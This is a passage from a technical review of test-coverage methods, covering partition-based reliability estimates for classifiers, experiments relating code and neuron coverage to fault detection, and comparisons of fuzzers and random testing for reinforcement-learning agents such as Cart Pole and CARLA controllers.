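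How much a wrong model matters depends on the safety target. In the grid world, the agent had to avoid the lava with certainty. That result stays valid if the tiles are more or less slippery than in the model, provided the model includes every direction the agent can slip. The drone's 95 percent target depends on the actual probabilities, so stronger wind could invalidate the result. If the model omits a danger, neither proof holds, which leaves only a record of what the agent chose in the states the testers checked.

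### Believed equivalence

Nobody has a complete model of a public road, so Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, use cells that experts only believe to be homogeneous. Testers revise a cell when a test disproves that belief.

Each cell is a combination of categories such as time of day (day or night) and whether there is a vehicle ahead (yes or no). Cheng and Yan say a system demonstrates "believed equivalence" if, within each cell, all the tests so far have the same result. This is weaker than homogeneity, which requires the same result for every possible input in the cell. A suite with one test per cell always satisfies the weaker definition, because no cell has a second test that could give a different result. Complete coverage with one test per cell is therefore no evidence that the experts chose the right categories.

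A second test in a cell can expose a badly chosen cell. Suppose the experts expect a camera system to detect any vehicle ahead in daylight, and it then misses a white truck in snow. If the developers consider this a fault, they change the system. If they decide that the system works as intended, they split the cell, for example by adding a category for snow or for white vehicles. They can always make the results match the experts' expectations by putting the surprising case in a category of its own. Hamlet and Taylor warned about this kind of reasoning in 1990, comparing it to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow.

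Cheng and Yan try to avoid cells that contain a single point. When the inputs are real numbers and the system is a neural network, they vary the surprising input slightly to see how far the different behaviour extends, and place the cut accordingly. They applied this method to networks for following a trajectory and for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead.

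Splitting also reduces coverage, because the new cells need tests. With 50 categories of two values each, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, so Cheng and Yan cover only every pair or triple of values. Covering all pairs takes at most 4,900 tests, and splitting one value in two adds no more than 98, few enough to run after every unexpected result on the road. The method avoids modelling errors because it requires no model of the environment, only a way to tell which category a situation belongs to and whether the result was right. But the next drive can refute any claim the method supports about an untested situation.

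### Weighting local robustness by use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, don't require cells to be homogeneous either. They estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input, using the earlier sum Σ *pᵢ*θᵢ, which weights each cell's failure rate by its share of use. They add a way to estimate these values for thousands of cells, most of which have little or no real data.

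They first choose cells small enough that all the inputs in one should have the same correct label, which in practice means smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels. For a set of points in a square, this gave a grid of 250 × 250 cells. They then estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the distribution of the collected data, and test random points within each cell to see how many the classifier gets wrong.

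A cell without any data has no known label, so Dong and colleagues treat the classifier's most common answer within the cell as correct. They assume that the classifier does better than chance in every cell. If it is consistently wrong throughout a cell, this method counts all its errors there as correct. This may explain why their estimated error probabilities were lower than the classifier's error rates on separate test data. For the points in the square, the estimate was 0.49 percent and the test error was 1.8 percent. In two similar examples, the estimates were 0.83 and 0.52 percent and the test errors were 8.0 and 0.79 percent.

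(The upper confidence limit for the first example, 0.4899 percent, barely exceeds the estimate. It fits the paper's formula only if the variance in the results is really a standard deviation. Taken as a variance, it gives a limit of about 0.9 percent, still half the test error.)

The largest data set was CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. A grid over every pixel value would have far too many cells, so Dong and colleagues tested a sample of small regions around real images and averaged the results, weighted by estimated use. The method needs no model of the environment, but the data must represent real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that training data often don't, because developers collect similar numbers of examples of each type. If conditions change, the weights may be wrong even if the error rates within the cells are still right. Engineers can then recalculate the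 total with new weights, as long as the new conditions don't lead to unsampled regions.

The method is for classifiers, and it assumes that nearly identical inputs need the same output. That is usually true of photographs, but it is a poor assumption for an agent, because two nearly identical Cart Pole states can need opposite pushes. An assessor could instead apply the formula to whole episodes and use a rule such as Cart Pole's 12-degree limit, rather than the agent's own outputs, to decide what counts as correct. But the assessor would still have to run episodes in every cell that matters, and using small cells would no longer reduce the testing needed.

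## Experiments on coverage in ordinary software and neural networks

How well a partition works depends on where the failures are, which testers of a new system don't know. Researchers can know this in an experiment, because they plant faults in a working program or restore old ones. They then run thousands of test suites and check whether those with high coverage find more of the faults. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary software.

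### Statement and branch coverage

Frankl and Weyuker (1988), in *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria*, define an adequacy criterion as a rule for deciding whether a program has had "enough" testing. Under statement coverage, every executable statement has to run in at least one test. Under branch coverage, every decision that splits the program's path has to come out both ways. (Decision coverage also includes decisions that don't split the path.)

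Suppose a program prices parcels and adds a surcharge if the parcel weighs more than 20 kilograms. A test with a 25-kilogram parcel runs every statement but takes only one of the two branches. Adding a test with a 3-kilogram parcel covers the other branch, so statement and branch coverage are both 100 percent. If the surcharge should have started at exactly 20 kilograms, both tests pass despite the fault.

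Other criteria are based on how a program uses data. The "all-uses" criterion, for example, requires tests that run from each place where a program sets a variable to each later place that uses that value. Frankl and Weyuker point out that for some programs, no test suite can satisfy most path-based criteria, because no input can make the program take certain paths, which are like the unreachable cells of a partition.

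### Better tests or just more tests

Adding tests to a suite raises its coverage and finds more faults. Coverage and fault detection can therefore rise together even if coverage itself does not help find faults.

Suppose the Cart Pole agent fails equally often in each of the 81 cells. A suite of 81 random tests would reach 63 percent of the cells on average and have a 16.7 percent chance of finding a failure. A suite of 500 would reach 99.8 percent on average and have a 68 percent chance. Coverage would therefore correlate with finding failures when suites of both sizes are pooled, but not among suites of the same size, because a test is equally likely to fail in every cell.

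Hutchins, Foster and colleagues (1994), in *Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria*, compared test sets of equal size. They planted realistic faults in seven programs to make 130 faulty versions, and generated several thousand test sets for each version. They used two coverage criteria. One was a stricter form of branch coverage, and the other was dataflow coverage, which measures how many of the links between where a program sets a variable and where it uses it are exercised by the tests.

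Hutchins and colleagues reported that test sets with more than 90 percent coverage usually found significantly more faults than random sets of the same size, and that raising coverage from 90 to 100 percent usually helped further. But they concluded that 100 percent coverage alone is not a reliable sign of an effective test set. The two coverage criteria often complemented each other.

Phyllis Frankl and her co-authors got less encouraging results. *All-uses vs mutation testing* (Hu, Frankl and Weiss, 1997) defines the effectiveness of a criterion as the probability that a test set satisfying it exposes a fault. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) summarises this line of work. On programs of at most 78 lines, all-uses coverage was related to effectiveness independently of suite size, but decision coverage was not. In another study,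 effectiveness didn't improve until coverage reached 80 percent, and then only slightly. On a C program of 5,905 lines, both kinds of coverage improved effectiveness, again mostly at high levels of coverage.

The early studies disagree about branch coverage, but several found that most of the benefit comes as coverage nears 100 percent, so raising it from 50 to 60 percent may help very little.

### Holding suite size fixed

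Inozemtseva and Holmes tested whether any of this held for large programs. They used five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code and built test suites by randomly sampling the developers' tests. For each program they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for a total of 31,000 suites across the five programs. They measured a suite's effectiveness by the share of mutants it detected.

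They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the ranking of suites by coverage matched their ranking by effectiveness. τ runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 0.8 means that about 90 percent of pairs of suites are in the same order in both rankings. When they ignored suite size, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95 for every program.

Holding suite size fixed always lowered the correlation, but by very different amounts. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and type of coverage. A correlation in that range is still useful.

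Even this correlation is partly automatic, since a suite cannot detect a mutant in a line it never runs. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore also divided the number of mutants each suite detected by the number in the lines it ran. This ratio measures how thoroughly a suite tests the code it runs. Among suites of the same size, the ratio's correlation with coverage was generally low.

For the database HSQLDB, this second measure gave a correlation of −0.35 when size was ignored. That result needs some caution because HSQLDB's full suite runs only 27 percent of the program's statements yet detected 99.6 percent of the mutants, which is possible only if nearly all the mutants were in that 27 percent.

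Stricter coverage criteria added little information, because the suites ranked almost identically by statement coverage, decision coverage and a still more demanding form, with τ above 0.9 between them. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that developers should use coverage to find under-tested code but not as a target for quality. They concede that their suites rarely reached the high levels at which earlier studies had found a benefit, but argue that a benefit which appears only at 90 percent coverage is of no practical use to most developers, who never reach that level.

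At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared hundreds of open-source projects, using each project's existing suite and an automatically generated one. Statement coverage best predicted mutant detection, and adding suite size to the model did not improve the prediction. They argue that comparing across projects matches practice, because developers usually have just one suite to evaluate.

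### Why the studies disagree

Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on an explanation, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They object to treating test set size as a separate cause that experimenters should hold fixed. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or reproduce a bug, and the number of tests follows from that. If trying to cover more code leads developers to write more tests, then holding the number fixed removes some of the effect the experiment is supposed to measure. The number is also somewhat arbitrary, because a developer can split one long test into ten short ones without changing what they check.

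Their second objection is statistical. When one variable is a yes or no, such as whether a suite finds a particular fault, its ordinary (Pearson) correlation with a normally distributed variable cannot reach 1. If a fraction *p* of the suites find the fault, the maximum is

*r*max = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. This gives 0.80 when half the suites find the fault and 0.58 when a tenth do. When one suite in a hundred does, it gives 0.27, which most guidelines would call a weak correlation although it is the strongest one possible.

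For example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect one of the faults in their data. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests finds that fault 91 percent of the time, so the correlation cannot exceed 0.56, and the limit is lower for larger suites. This is a strong criticism of a 2018 study that correlated the detection of mutants with the detection of single real faults. It doesn't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who compared the rankings of two proportions, so their result for Joda Time still needs another explanation.

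Chen, Gopinath and colleagues then compared test suites without relying on correlations. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they built suites by going through the developers' tests in random order and keeping a test only if it covered something new. At every size, these suites were more likely on average to find the fault than random suites of the same size. Choosing tests by the mutants they detect worked no better at those sizes. Once coverage was complete, however, only mutants could still guide the choice of further tests.

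In the same experiment, a suite that found the fault often stopped finding it after tests were removed, even though the remaining tests still gave complete coverage. Using mutants instead of coverage to decide which tests to remove weakened fault detection much less.

They also propose a measure called probabilistic coupling, the probability that a test detects a given fault if it reaches a given statement or other test goal. For the tests that reach a statement, this is the failure rate θᵢ from the detection formulas.

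### Coverage as a target

In most of these studies, experimenters measured the coverage of tests written for other reasons, but tools can also generate tests solely to raise coverage. In *On the Danger of Coverage Directed Test Case Generation*, Staats, Gay and colleagues (2012) compared the two uses of coverage on four avionics systems and an example from NASA. Suites generated to reach coverage were less effective than random suites of the same size. Using coverage to supplement random testing worked far better.

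In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015) extended the study to seven systems, adding two parts of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. They used coverage as a target by having a model checker (a program that searches for inputs leading to a stated condition) produce a test for each item to cover. They used it as a supplement by generating 1,000 random tests and keeping only those that covered something new. They compared every suite with purely random tests of the same total length.

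The table shows the median percentage of planted faults that each kind of suite found. The criterion is decision coverage, and the test oracle checks only the system's outputs.

| System | Generated for coverage | Random, same length | Random, filtered by coverage | Random, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 34.2 | 57.6 | 80.7 | 77.8 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 31.0 | 41.1 | 61.7 | 57.3 |
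| Cockpit display 1 | 13.1 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 32.6 |
| Cockpit display 2 | 48.1 | 70.8 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| Shuttle docking | 20.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Infusion manager | 25.5 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Infusion alarms | 35.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 13.8 |

On the first four systems, the generated suites and the filtered random suites all had 100 percent decision coverage. For the first cockpit display, one kind found 13 percent of the faults and the other found 34 percent. The random suites of matching length found almost equal shares, so length doesn't explain the difference.

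The generated tests did badly because they were short, often only one or two steps, and left most inputs at zero. They reached the required branch but ended before a wrong value could affect an output. When Gay and colleagues used an oracle that also checked every internal variable, the generated suites for the first cockpit display found 83 percent of the faults. A tester of a Cart Pole agent would make the same mistake by ending each episode as soon as the cart entered the required cell. The tests would achieve full coverage but miss any failure that came later, such as the pole falling after another 200 steps.

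Gay and colleagues also tried a criterion that addresses this by requiring the effect of each tested condition to reach something the oracle checks. Suites generated for it found 90.5 percent of the faults in the first cockpit display, compared with 83.5 percent for random tests of the same length. However, this criterion is harder to satisfy, and the suites generated for the docking system reached only 51 percent coverage.

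Random testing did far worse on the last three systems. Large parts of these systems run only after a particular sequence of events, which random tests seldom produce. In the docking system, random tests covered 58 percent of the decisions and found 2 percent of the faults. The generated tests covered 98 percent of the decisions but found only a fifth of the faults.

The infusion pump also had real faults made by its developers, most of them omissions. For example, nobody had written the check that stops an infusion from starting when the drug reservoir is empty. Coverage of the existing code gives a tester no reason to try a situation that the developers forgot. Aviation standards require tests of the most critical software to meet a strict criterion called MC/DC, under which they must show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome. On the infusion manager,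 1.8 percent of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3 percent of random tests.

### Neuron coverage

Code coverage tells a tester almost nothing about a neural network, because the same few lines of arithmetic process every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100 percent of the code. They proposed counting neurons, the network's individual computing units. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test. For a test suite *T* and a network with a set *N* of neurons, neuron coverage is

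NC(*T*, *t*) = |{*n* in *N* : *f*(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|,

where *f*(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* on input *x*. The single input that ran all the code covered less than 10 percent of the neurons.

DeepXplore, a testing tool by Pei and colleagues, changes ordinary inputs step by step to activate neurons that no test has activated yet and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong, so the tool can find likely errors without anyone labeling the image. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on five data sets and found thousands of errors. In one case, slightly darkening a picture of a road made a steering network turn right, into a guard rail, instead of left. Retraining on the new inputs raised accuracy by up to 3 percent.

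This shows that the tool finds errors, but not that neuron coverage is the reason, since the search also aimed for disagreement. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors. Their motivating example also shows a weakness in the measure. They imagine a network that mistakes a clown's face for a car because its "nose" and "red" neurons are active together. A suite with one ordinary face and one red car activates both neurons, so both count as covered even though no test includes a red nose.

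The choice of threshold affects neuron coverage as much as the choice of bins affects grid coverage. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured the neuron coverage of a 54-layer image classifier on one fixed set of test images. Coverage was 99.95 percent with a threshold of 0.3 and 20.36 percent with a threshold of 0.9. An 11-layer network of another design had coverage well below the classifier's at the lower threshold (87.6 percent) but slightly higher at the higher threshold (21.3 percent).

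Other measures divide each neuron's range of outputs during training into *k* sections and count the sections that the tests reach. For the 54-layer network, Li and colleagues measured 99 percent coverage with 10 sections per neuron and 58 percent with 10,000.

### Does neuron coverage find defects?

Several groups have tested whether raising neuron coverage exposes more defects or improves networks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes two of these studies. Harel-Canada and colleagues took a standard attack, which changes an image's pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error, and added a term that rewards neuron coverage. The attack became worse at producing misclassified images. Yan and colleagues used DeepHunter, a coverage-driven tool, to generate images for retraining. Network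 quality did not rise with coverage, and the standard attack, without the coverage term, found more defects than DeepHunter.

Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the second study on four data sets and nine networks and confirmed both findings. They also split DeepHunter's images into those that had raised coverage and those that had not, and retrained networks on each group. The resulting networks did not differ significantly in quality. This is fairly direct evidence against neuron coverage, because both groups came from the same tool and differed in whether they had raised coverage.

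Their results still provide some support for using coverage-driven tools. Retraining on images from either DeepHunter or the attack did not repair the defects that the other had found, so each method evidently finds failures that the other misses. The defects remained even when Yang, Shi and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changing pixel values, although Yan and colleagues had suggested that the difference arose because DeepHunter can also rotate and blur images. A tester might reasonably run both tools, without drawing conclusions from the coverage figure.

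These studies mostly measure robustness to deliberately altered images, so neuron coverage could still be useful for other purposes. In 2025, eight years after DeepXplore, Guo and colleagues surveyed 89 papers and described the link between coverage and errors as an assumption behind coverage-guided testing. They listed the relationship between structural coverage and the aims of testing among the field's open challenges.

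### The case for measuring coverage anyway

Nearly all of these results are compatible with using code coverage to find untested code. HSQLDB's own test suite never runs 73 percent of the program's statements, so it cannot find a fault in any of them. This is true regardless of how well coverage correlates with fault detection or where faults are likely to be. Coverage also reveals such gaps when every test passes, which is when developers most need to know whether the program is good or the tests are weak. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find these gaps, and the experiment on 231 real faults suggests that it is better to aim the next test at uncovered code than to pick one at random.

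The argument is weaker for neurons. At a threshold of 0.9, about 80 percent of the 54-layer network's neurons remained uncovered after ten thousand images. But a neuron with an output of 0.5 still affects the layers after it, so an uncovered neuron may have contributed to every answer the network gave. Testers can often tell from an unexecuted line of code what kind of input is missing, but they can't tell this from a neuron, even one that output zero for every image.

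### From lines of code to a policy

The experiments on code rely on each planted fault being in a particular line, so that a test can't expose the fault without running that line. A trained policy uses the same parameters in every cell, so researchers can't plant a fault in one cell as they would in one line of code.

Part of the argument for statement coverage also applies to cells drawn over starting configurations. If an agent fails only from starts in one cell, tests from other cells cannot reveal the failure, so an untested cell is a gap in the evidence, provided the agent can meet that situation in use. But a single pass in a cell is weaker evidence than a single pass through a statement, because inputs that reach the same statement at least go through the same operation there, while two starts in a grid cell have in common only that the partition groups them together.

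The percentages don't carry over to grids either. Hutchins and colleagues saw a benefit when tests covered more than 90 percent of a program's edges, which programmers had created by writing separate code for separate cases. The meaning of 90 percent coverage on a grid depends on how many bins the tester chose.

The lessons about experimental design apply to agents with little change. A comparison of coverage-guided and random testing needs suites of equal size or running time, and episodes long enough for a mistake to have consequences. A partition can also omit relevant conditions, much as the infusion pump lacked checks. A grid over the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity has no cell for a worn hinge or a gust of wind, so testers can fill every cell without testing either.

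## Experiments on coverage in testing reinforcement-learning agents

Most trained agents still fail from some starting states, and a simulator can run them hundreds of thousands of times. Researchers can therefore compare testing methods by counting the failures each one finds, without planting faults. Several of these methods use coverage to choose the next test. If coverage is a good guide to failures, these methods should find more failures than random testing does, and more than the same methods find with coverage switched off.

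### Coverage criteria for agents

Most coverage criteria list a set of items and count how many the tests reach. The table shows the number of items for Cart Pole if each of its four values is divided into three bins.

| Criterion | What the tests have to reach | Items for Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Binned state coverage | each cell of a grid over the states | 81 |
| State-action coverage | each cell together with each action | 162 |
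| Pairwise coverage | each combination of bins for any two values | 54 |
| Boundary coverage | the lower and upper end of each value's range | 8 |
| Abstract-state coverage | each group of states with similar value estimates | depends on the agent |
| Neuron coverage | an output above the threshold from each neuron | depends on the network |

Some of these coverage criteria are much easier to satisfy than they sound. Humanoid has 47 starting values, so boundary coverage has 94 items. Two tests cover them all, one with every value at its minimum and one with every value at its maximum.

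Nine tests are enough for pairwise coverage of Humanoid when each of its 47 values has two bins, low and high, even though there are 4,324 combinations to cover. In the first test, every value is low. In the other eight, each value is high in exactly five tests, and no two values are high in the same five. This is possible because there are 56 ways to choose five tests out of eight, and only 47 are needed. Any two of these sets of five overlap, so any two values are both high in at least one test. Because the sets differ, there is also a test in which only the first value is high and another in which only the second is. The first test covers the remaining combination, in which both are low.

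This suite scores 100 percent but reaches only nine of the 1.4 × 10¹⁴ cells in the full grid. Suppose an agent falls whenever three particular values are all high. It fails in an eighth of all episodes, but for some choices of the three values, none of the nine tests sets all three high, so the agent passes all nine. Nine random tests would catch it 70 percent of the time. Passing nine random tests is still weak evidence, since it supports only a failure rate below 28 percent at 95 percent confidence.

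Cells can also follow the agent's view of the environment. Many agents estimate, for each available action, the total reward they can expect after taking it. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use these estimates to group states in a testing tool called STARLA. Two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ belong to the same abstract state if, for every action *a*,

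⌈*Q*(*s*₁, *a*)/*d*⌉ = ⌈*Q*(*s*₂, *a*)/*d*⌉,

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the agent's estimate, *d* is the width of a bucket, and the brackets mean rounding up. With *d* = 5, a Cart Pole state with estimates of 47 for pushing left and 44 for pushing right falls in buckets 10 and 9. So does a state with estimates of 46 and 43. A looser rule, under which two states are similar if their estimates differ by less than some amount, would not give a partition. State A could be similar to B and B to C without A being similar to C.

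Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that a tester may treat two states as the same if the agent gives them the same estimates, because the agent perceives no difference between them. This is reasonable for studying the agent's decisions but risky for a safety claim, because an agent that overlooks a danger may well give the dangerous state and a harmless one the same estimates. Both states then fall in one cell, and a visit to the harmless state covers that cell even if the dangerous state is never tested.

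STARLA uses the abstract states to train a classifier that predicts which episodes will fail, then searches for such episodes with a genetic algorithm. On Cart Pole and Mountain Car, it found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes. Grouping states this way is evidently useful for predicting failures, but STARLA doesn't try to reach every group, so its success is little evidence for abstract-state coverage.

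Grids are impractical for states with many dimensions. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses t-SNE, a technique for mapping high-dimensional data, to place the visited states on a two-dimensional map, and counts the occupied squares of a grid on that map. Starting episodes from unexplored states raised this coverage by 19.5 percent and the reward per episode by 42.3 percent over 50 training runs on Cart Pole. But t-SNE produces a new map for every batch of episodes, so the same square can represent different states in different batches. The experiment also measured reward during training rather than failures during testing.

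There is less evidence on neuron coverage in agents. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* describes a study by Trujillo and colleagues of two agents learning Mountain Car. High neuron coverage was not associated with high reward, and an agent could reach maximum coverage by exploring excessively.

### MDPFuzz and its replication

MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that Pang, Yuan and Wang published in 2022, measures coverage without any cells. It fits a Gaussian mixture model (a sum of bell-shaped curves) to the states visited so far, and treats an episode as new if the model gives it a low probability density. For an episode with states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, the density is

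*p*(*s*₀) × ∏ *p*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)/*p*(*s*ₜ),

where *p*(*s*ₜ) is the density of a single state and *p*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) is the density of two successive states. Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one, so an episode can be new because of an unusual move between familiar states. The measure can rank episodes by novelty. It gives no percentage, because there is no list of items to complete.

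MDPFuzz keeps a pool of starts and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a start from the pool, favouring those where a small change in the start makes a large difference to the reward.
2. Alter the start slightly and run an episode from it.
3. If the agent fails, record the failure.
4. If it passes, add the altered start to the pool when the episode earned less reward than the one from the original start, or when its density is below a threshold.

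MDPFuzz uses coverage only in the last condition of step 4. Without that condition, it still works as a fuzzer, guided by reward and by sensitivity to small changes. Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with and without the density model in 12-hour runs on four tasks, and reported that it found more failures with the model.

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reached the opposite conclusion and found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, for example, the pool filled up with the final states of episodes instead of their initial states. The version without coverage existed for only one task, and it still spent time calculating densities it never used, which would have made it look worse than it was.

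After they repaired the code, the version without coverage found more failures on three of the four tasks, partly because it was faster. On those three tasks, it ran as many tests in less than six hours as the full MDPFuzz ran in the whole session. The exception was CARLA, a driving simulator in which each test takes so long that the density calculations add relatively little time.

To separate the effect of coverage guidance from that of speed, Mazouni and Gotlieb wrote their own implementation and gave each method 5,000 tests on seven tasks. The version without coverage found at least as many failures on every task. The difference was clear on only two, CARLA, where it found 33 percent more failures, and ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where it found 175 percent more. On the other five, the density model barely changed the number of failures but more than doubled the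 running time. They also tried 20 combinations of the model's settings and found none that justified keeping it.

In CARLA, coverage helped with the repaired original code but hurt with the new implementation. Each comparison used only three runs, so neither result is firm.

Both versions found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks, so reward and sensitivity were useful guides even though density wasn't. On the seventh, Lunar Lander, the three methods performed equally. The Lunar Lander agent failed in only about 0.5 percent of episodes, the lowest rate of the seven, and a safety case would normally concern an agent that fails at least as rarely.

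### Crashes per hour and crashes per test

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five tools with random testing on Mountain Car, CARLA and BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground. Each method had 12 hours per task, and they repeated every run with five random seeds. They counted a failure, or "crash", only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded in the same test, which excludes most tests that no agent could pass.

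Besides MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, the tools were SeqDivFuzz, G-Model and QDFuzz. SeqDivFuzz compares the states in a running episode with those of earlier episodes and stops the episode if they are too similar. G-Model trains a generative model on normal tests and uses it to produce unusual ones. QDFuzz looks for failures that differ in how the agent behaves. The table gives the averages for two of the tasks.

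| Method | BipedalWalker: tests | Crashes | Crashes per 100 tests | CARLA: tests | Crashes | Crashes per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3 |
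| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8 |

On BipedalWalker, random testing found 83 times as many crashes as SeqDivFuzz, almost entirely because it ran 60 times as many tests. Each of its tests was only about 1.4 times as likely to produce a crash.

Kang and colleagues suggest that SeqDivFuzz did badly because state coverage is only weakly related to crashes. The evidence from crashes per test is mixed. SeqDivFuzz found fewer crashes per test than random testing on BipedalWalker and CARLA but more on Mountain Car, with 1.21 per 100 tests against 0.91. The time it spent comparing episodes hurt its results far more, and on BipedalWalker it also ran out of starting states to alter before the 12 hours were over.

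CureFuzz's total of 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker also needs care, because it did not vary between runs and equals the number of starts each tool was given. CureFuzz discards starts aggressively, so it probably stopped using each one after its first crash. If so, the total reflects a limit built into the tool and is weak evidence about whether curiosity is a good guide.

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three tasks, but coverage guidance may not be the reason. Kang and colleagues ran an "updated version" because the replication had found that simpler rules often beat the original coverage guidance. They don't state whether that version still used the density model, but its speed suggests that it didn't. *Curiosity-Driven Testing* reports that the original tool's analysis alone took about 0.97 seconds per test on BipedalWalker, while Kang and colleagues' version took 0.12 seconds per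 test, including the simulation. The two groups used different computers, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

Whether crashes per hour or crashes per test matters more depends on how long each test takes. In a fast simulator, random testing can make up for finding fewer crashes per test by running more tests. On a physical robot, or in a simulator as slow as CARLA, every method runs roughly the same number of tests per hour, so finding more crashes per test matters a lot.

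For a safety claim, random testing has an advantage that neither measure captures. Its crashes per test estimate the agent's failure rate over the distribution of starts, excluding the few failures that the second agent shared. The figure of 15.2 for MDPFuzz on CARLA does not estimate this rate, because the tool is designed to return to places where the agent does badly.

Kang and colleagues' counts of "unique" crashes can also overstate how varied the crashes are. Two crashes are distinct if they differ in either the start or the path that followed, so two almost identical crashes count twice. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA crashes by how the car moved, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes formed 2.0 groups on average, and random testing's 157 formed 6.2, so a developer might learn more from random testing's crashes even though there were fewer of them.

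### Finding the first failure

For an agent that rarely fails, the time it takes to find a crash may matter more than the total number of crashes found. Lin and colleagues measured that time on four agents that each failed in fewer than 0.3 percent of random tests. Their method, PRT, places each new test in a large gap left by earlier tests and favours starting states that are expected to be difficult.

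In one dimension, PRT picks a value far from the earlier tests. Suppose those tests used the values 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 from the nearest test, but the end of the scale is 0.3 from the nearest test, so the next value will be close to 1. With several dimensions, PRT chooses one value at a time, starting with the dimension that has the largest gap. After each choice, it mainly uses the earlier tests near that value to choose the next one.

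The rule favours the edges of the space, which suits Cart Pole because extreme starts are the hardest to recover from. In Mountain Car, the hardest start should be at rest in the bottom of the valley, so Lin and colleagues changed the rule to favour the middle of the ranges. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
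|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

The averages are imprecise because they cover only 20 repetitions. Based on the failure rates from 100,000 tests, random testing should need about 442 tests on Cart Pole and 893 on Humanoid, so chance made its results somewhat worse than expected on both. PRT's lead on Cart Pole is far too large to be due to chance. On Humanoid, PRT's lead over random testing was statistically significant, but its lead over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search was not.

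MDPFuzz did badly on Cart Pole because every successful episode earns the same reward, so rewards couldn't guide the search towards failures. In Mountain Car, the reward is lower the longer the car takes to reach the flag, and the starts that lead to failure are surrounded by starts with low rewards. A search that moves towards lower rewards therefore leads directly to the failures. In Lunar Lander, the rewards were misleading because some starts in the middle of the space earned low rewards even though the agent landed safely.

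MDPFuzz's win on Mountain Car also depends on which tests are counted. Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 random starts from which the agent had passed, and did not count these as tests. The Mountain Car agent fails in 0.056 percent of random tests, so a tester who had to collect those 2,000 passes would have about a two-thirds chance of finding a failure before MDPFuzz began its search.

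The density model was too slow to use on Humanoid. MDPFuzz needed about 553 seconds to analyze one test, so preparing the 2,000 starts would have taken more than 12 days. Lin and colleagues switched the model off for that task, so the figure of 1,268 comes from a fuzzer that did not use coverage.

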